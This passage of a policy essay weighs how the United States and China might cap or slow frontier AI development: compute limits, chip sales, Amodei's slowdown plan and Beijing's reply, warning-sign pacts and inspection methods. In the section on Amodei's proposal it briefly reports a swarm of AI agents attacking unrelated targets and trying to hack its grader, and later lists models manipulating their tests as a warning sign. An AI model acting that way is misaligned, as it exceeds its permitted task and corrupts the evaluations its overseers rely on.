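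Chinese companies also rent computing power abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade report citing the South China Morning Post, puts this at about 1 million H100s in 2026, or twelve times Horinger's capacity, and forecasts 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The forecast predates Washington's move in November to restrict such rentals. A cap that counted only machines in China would miss a large part of what Chinese developers use. If it counted rented machines, the treaty would have to specify whether they fall under the tenant's limit or the host's.

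### Chips, models and money

Washington has already sold China some of the chip access it could have traded for a limit. In May 2026 it approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to ten of China's biggest technology companies, according to AlterNet's *Trump chip deal with China 'a complete own goal'* (2026). Months earlier, The National Interest's *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (2025) had criticized the United States for getting little in return for chips China did not want. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*, on the earlier sale of the weaker H20, finds that the American hope of keeping China dependent on American technology conflicts with Beijing's drive for self-reliance.

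Access is therefore awkward to offer China. A leader wants to be able to cut off a latecomer that cheats, so it would rather rent out computing power than sell chips, and would rather sell chips than the machines that make them. A latecomer that fears an embargo prefers the reverse. Chip-making equipment would probably be the most convincing compensation for China, but it would also help China most if China later broke the cap.

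Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, agree that Beijing will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They think Washington should be ready to use the threat of throttling China to get a mutual agreement. The United States also used threats to keep West Germany and South Korea from building nuclear weapons, but it was protecting both countries at the time. Without a similar benefit, Beijing may see the threat as more of the containment it already complains about.

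Middle powers would be easier to satisfy than the leading AI countries. A treaty could oblige the leading countries to sell them each new model at the same time and price as to customers at home, and to keep a copy that the supplier could not switch off in the buyer's own data centres. Poorer countries could receive money for computing power and for staff to test models. The leading countries could also promise a share of the profits from advanced AI. Nobody knows how large these will be, so governments might find it easier to agree on a percentage now than on a sum later.

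The ozone treaty's extra time for latecomers is harder to adapt to AI. A ten-year delay would probably exempt a latecomer for most of the period in which a limit on AI mattered. An AI treaty could instead let the latecomer keep building until its models matched those the leader had on the day both signed. This would prevent lock-in, but the leader would lose its advantage and would probably refuse for the same reason it would refuse an equal cap.

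### An equal role

For China, an equal role would mean as many inspectors as the United States, and inspections in Virginia as well as Inner Mongolia. The joint agency of Argentina and Brazil is the closest model. Equal votes on punishment would be a mistake, because each country could block any finding against itself. It would be safer to give both the same evidence and let each decide whether to leave the treaty.

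Formal equality in an agreement may not be enough for Beijing. *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (Townhall, 2026) recounts an exchange in which its writer mentioned Cold War nuclear cooperation to a counterpart in Beijing, who replied: "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." This is one remark by an unnamed person, but it suggests that some people in Beijing associate such agreements with Soviet decline, even though Moscow had won rough parity.

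### Amodei's slowdown and Beijing's reply

The most discussed proposal of 2026 offered China almost none of these terms. On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He argued that AI was speeding up its own development, and he cited an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face in which a swarm of AI agents had attacked targets unrelated to its task and tried to hack the system grading it. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

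His plan has three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what its rivals did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

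Amodei wrote that developers could do this "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chip-making equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access. In the worked example, this amounts to freezing the two sides at 100 to 15 and embargoing the side with 15.

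China's Commerce Ministry called the essay proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese commentator on technology policy, said Amodei accepted that a slowdown would eventually need China's cooperation but openly sought to widen the American lead. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) quotes a milder version of this objection from Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, who asked what cooperation on safety would look like if Washington also restricted China's access to computing power.

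The Chinese objection to these terms is sound, since few latecomers would accept them. But Beijing was replying to a company's chief executive, and it might respond differently to an offer from a government. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht and Singer (2026) think Beijing's position could change if Chinese companies find signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

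Americans raised other objections. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that the race is dangerous but points out that Anthropic is winning it, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. In the Perry World House collection, the political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period when nobody knows how close a rival is to artificial general intelligence. On her account, a slowdown could prolong that period unless the evaluators' reports gave each side a clearer view of the other's progress.

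In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, again rejected a full pause and described his third step as coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei argues that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions and supports three bills on chip controls.

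One argument for this combination is that it would strengthen Washington's bargaining position. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues that a longer American lead would buy time to manage risks and give Washington more leverage in negotiations. But that leverage would lead to a treaty only if Washington were willing to give some of it up, and Amodei has not said what China could do to have the controls lifted.

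### Warning signs, a cartel and a moratorium

In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Shlomit Wagman (2026), a Harvard fellow who once led Israel's anti-money-laundering agency, proposes a pact for governments that do not trust each other. They would agree in advance on warning signs rather than on how fast AI may progress. These signs could include AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, models getting better at manipulating their tests, or an unusual jump in computing power. If the signs showed that a dangerous capability was approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, specified kinds of development would slow or stop. Cheating would need to be detectable and have consequences serious enough that compliance made sense.

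The pact appeals to both governments' fear of losing control without requiring either to give up the race. The leader's models would probably show the warning signs first, so if only the leader had to stop, the latecomer could catch up. If both had to stop at once, the latecomer would remain behind during a temporary freeze. Most of the warning signs would also appear in a developer's own records, which a rival could not see.

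Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, suggest in the Perry World House collection that governments stop trying to limit AI itself. Instead, leading states and companies would form an "AI cartel" and enforce standards that make military systems recognisable, for example with special hardware or watermarks that others can verify. Companies would join to win government contracts and avoid losing access to large markets.

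A cartel could ease the security dilemma, but it would do little for a government that fears falling behind, because it would not limit the leading state. A state could also run a military system without the markings, and states outside the cartel would have to accept standards that others wrote.

The campaign group ControlAI goes much further in *A Narrow Path*. It proposes a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful models, a ban on AI that improves other AI, and licences for models above a certain size. National regulators independent of political decision-making would enforce the rules. Red-teaming the plan, which means searching it for ways to fail, shows several weak points in China:

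- Chinese regulators answer to the Communist Party, so they could not easily overrule a company that the leadership wanted to succeed.
- Local officials profit from successful companies. After Beijing ordered cleaner air in 2013, officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors until the central government sent its own inspectors.
- A developer could train several smaller models that each stay under the licensing threshold, then merge them.
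- China might comply while it needs foreign chips and leave once it can make its own.

China's nuclear power industry suggests a remedy for the first problem. Its regulators also sit inside Party-led ministries, but they work with IAEA inspectors. An AI treaty could likewise require competent regulators and outside checks rather than regulatory independence. The last problem is the most serious, and it applies equally to the United States, which could leave as soon as it felt sure of winning alone. From the start, the plan would need to offer benefits that a state would lose by leaving, such as chips with built-in controls or senior posts in joint research projects.

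### Whether a short lead is decisive

A government that believes a lead of a few months could decide a war will reject any deal that leaves it slightly behind. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) accepts that the United States cannot stop while China continues, but asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination. Amodei's strongest reply is that progress has sped up. If AI advances twice as fast as before, a six-month lead contains as much progress as a one-year lead used to.

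*America First* argues that only the United States can produce a frontier model, and asks whether it could therefore slow down without China's agreement. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* adds that slower American progress would also slow China's, because Chinese developers would have less capable American models to draw on. American security agencies said in September that Chinese developers were "distilling" American models, or extracting those models' abilities to improve their own. China's Commerce Ministry called the charge groundless. If Chinese progress does depend heavily on American models, a leader that slowed down alone would do much better than the payoff of 0 in the earlier game.

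Researchers could help settle the matter by tracking whether the gap between the best American and Chinese models grows as AI does more of the research. They could also run a contest in which new models attack practice networks protected by defenders using models three, six and twelve months older. If the defence held against models a year ahead, governments would have less reason to fear a rival with a short lead, at least in cyberwarfare. If it failed against models only three months ahead, a treaty would have to keep the two sides' AI capabilities very close.

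### Whether inspectors can check computing power without seeing secrets

Outsiders can already learn a lot about data centres from satellite images. Cottier and Bye used images of Horinger to identify the cooling units on each building and estimate how much heat they could remove, which shows roughly how much power the machines inside can use. They then used Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips were probably there. Water vapour above a cooling tower and traces of moving fans suggested that buildings were operating.

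Their estimate for the site still ranges from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s. If a treaty capped a site at 80,000, this method could expose a country that had installed half a million, but not one that had installed 100,000. The method also cannot show what the chips are being used for.

The blog post *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) separates methods each side can use alone from those that need the other's cooperation. With cooperation, chips could record snapshots of a model during training, and inspectors could compare these with the run the developer declared. Chinese chip makers would have to build in the recorders, and both governments would have to trust the recorders. Amodei's embedded evaluators would see more, but Wagman points out that they solve the problem inside a laboratory, not between rivals. Washington is unlikely to let evaluators who answer to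 Beijing into Anthropic, whose models help the Pentagon choose targets.

Leicht and Singer call the science of verification "nascent". Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* suggests learning from Project Vela, an American research programme on detecting nuclear tests, and from the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists measured explosions at each other's test sites.

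A similar experiment could show whether AI inspections work. Each government would set up a trial data centre and secretly run a forbidden training job on some days. Inspectors would try to identify those days from the centre's records, while a second team tried to extract other secrets from the same records. If inspectors caught 90 per cent of the forbidden jobs and the second team learned nothing useful, limiting would be the better choice in the earlier game whenever a state thought its rival more than 20 per cent likely to comply. If every method that caught cheating also revealed secrets, a cap verified by inspections would probably not be achievable.

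The United States and China could begin without a treaty. IFP, an American think tank, recommends using their new AI dialogue to prepare verification measures. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) recommends that the dialogue also cover a slowdown, and suggests starting with shared research and a definition of urgent safety concerns.

### Whether falling costs empty a cap of meaning

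A cap on computing power limits chips, but governments fear the AI capabilities those chips make possible. Castillo and Chan report that Chinese models are often cheaper to use than American ones and, by some measures, just as capable. Suppose better methods halve the computing power needed for a given capability every year. A latecomer frozen at 15 units of computing power could then do more in three years than the leader can do today with 100. To hold capability constant, the cap would have to halve every year, which few governments would accept.

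A cap on training alone would not prevent developers from improving a finished model by letting it work longer on each question. SALT I had a similar weakness, because it froze missile launchers but did not stop both sides from fitting more warheads to each missile.

A cap on all computing power would still limit how many experiments a developer could run and how many copies of a model could work at once, and it would keep the leader from pulling further ahead by buying more chips. Falling costs would weaken the treaty more, because countries and companies outside it could enter the field. If a small company could afford to develop a dangerous capability, an agreement between Washington and Beijing would no longer contain it.

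The best test would be to measure how much computing power developers need to match last year's best models without copying them. If they need only a hundredth as much as those models used, a cap on chips would gain little time, and a pact based on warning signs would make more sense, even though rivals would find it harder to check. If the newest capabilities keep requiring the largest data centres, a cap could hold for years, and it would matter a great deal whether China's share was 7, 15 or 30 units.
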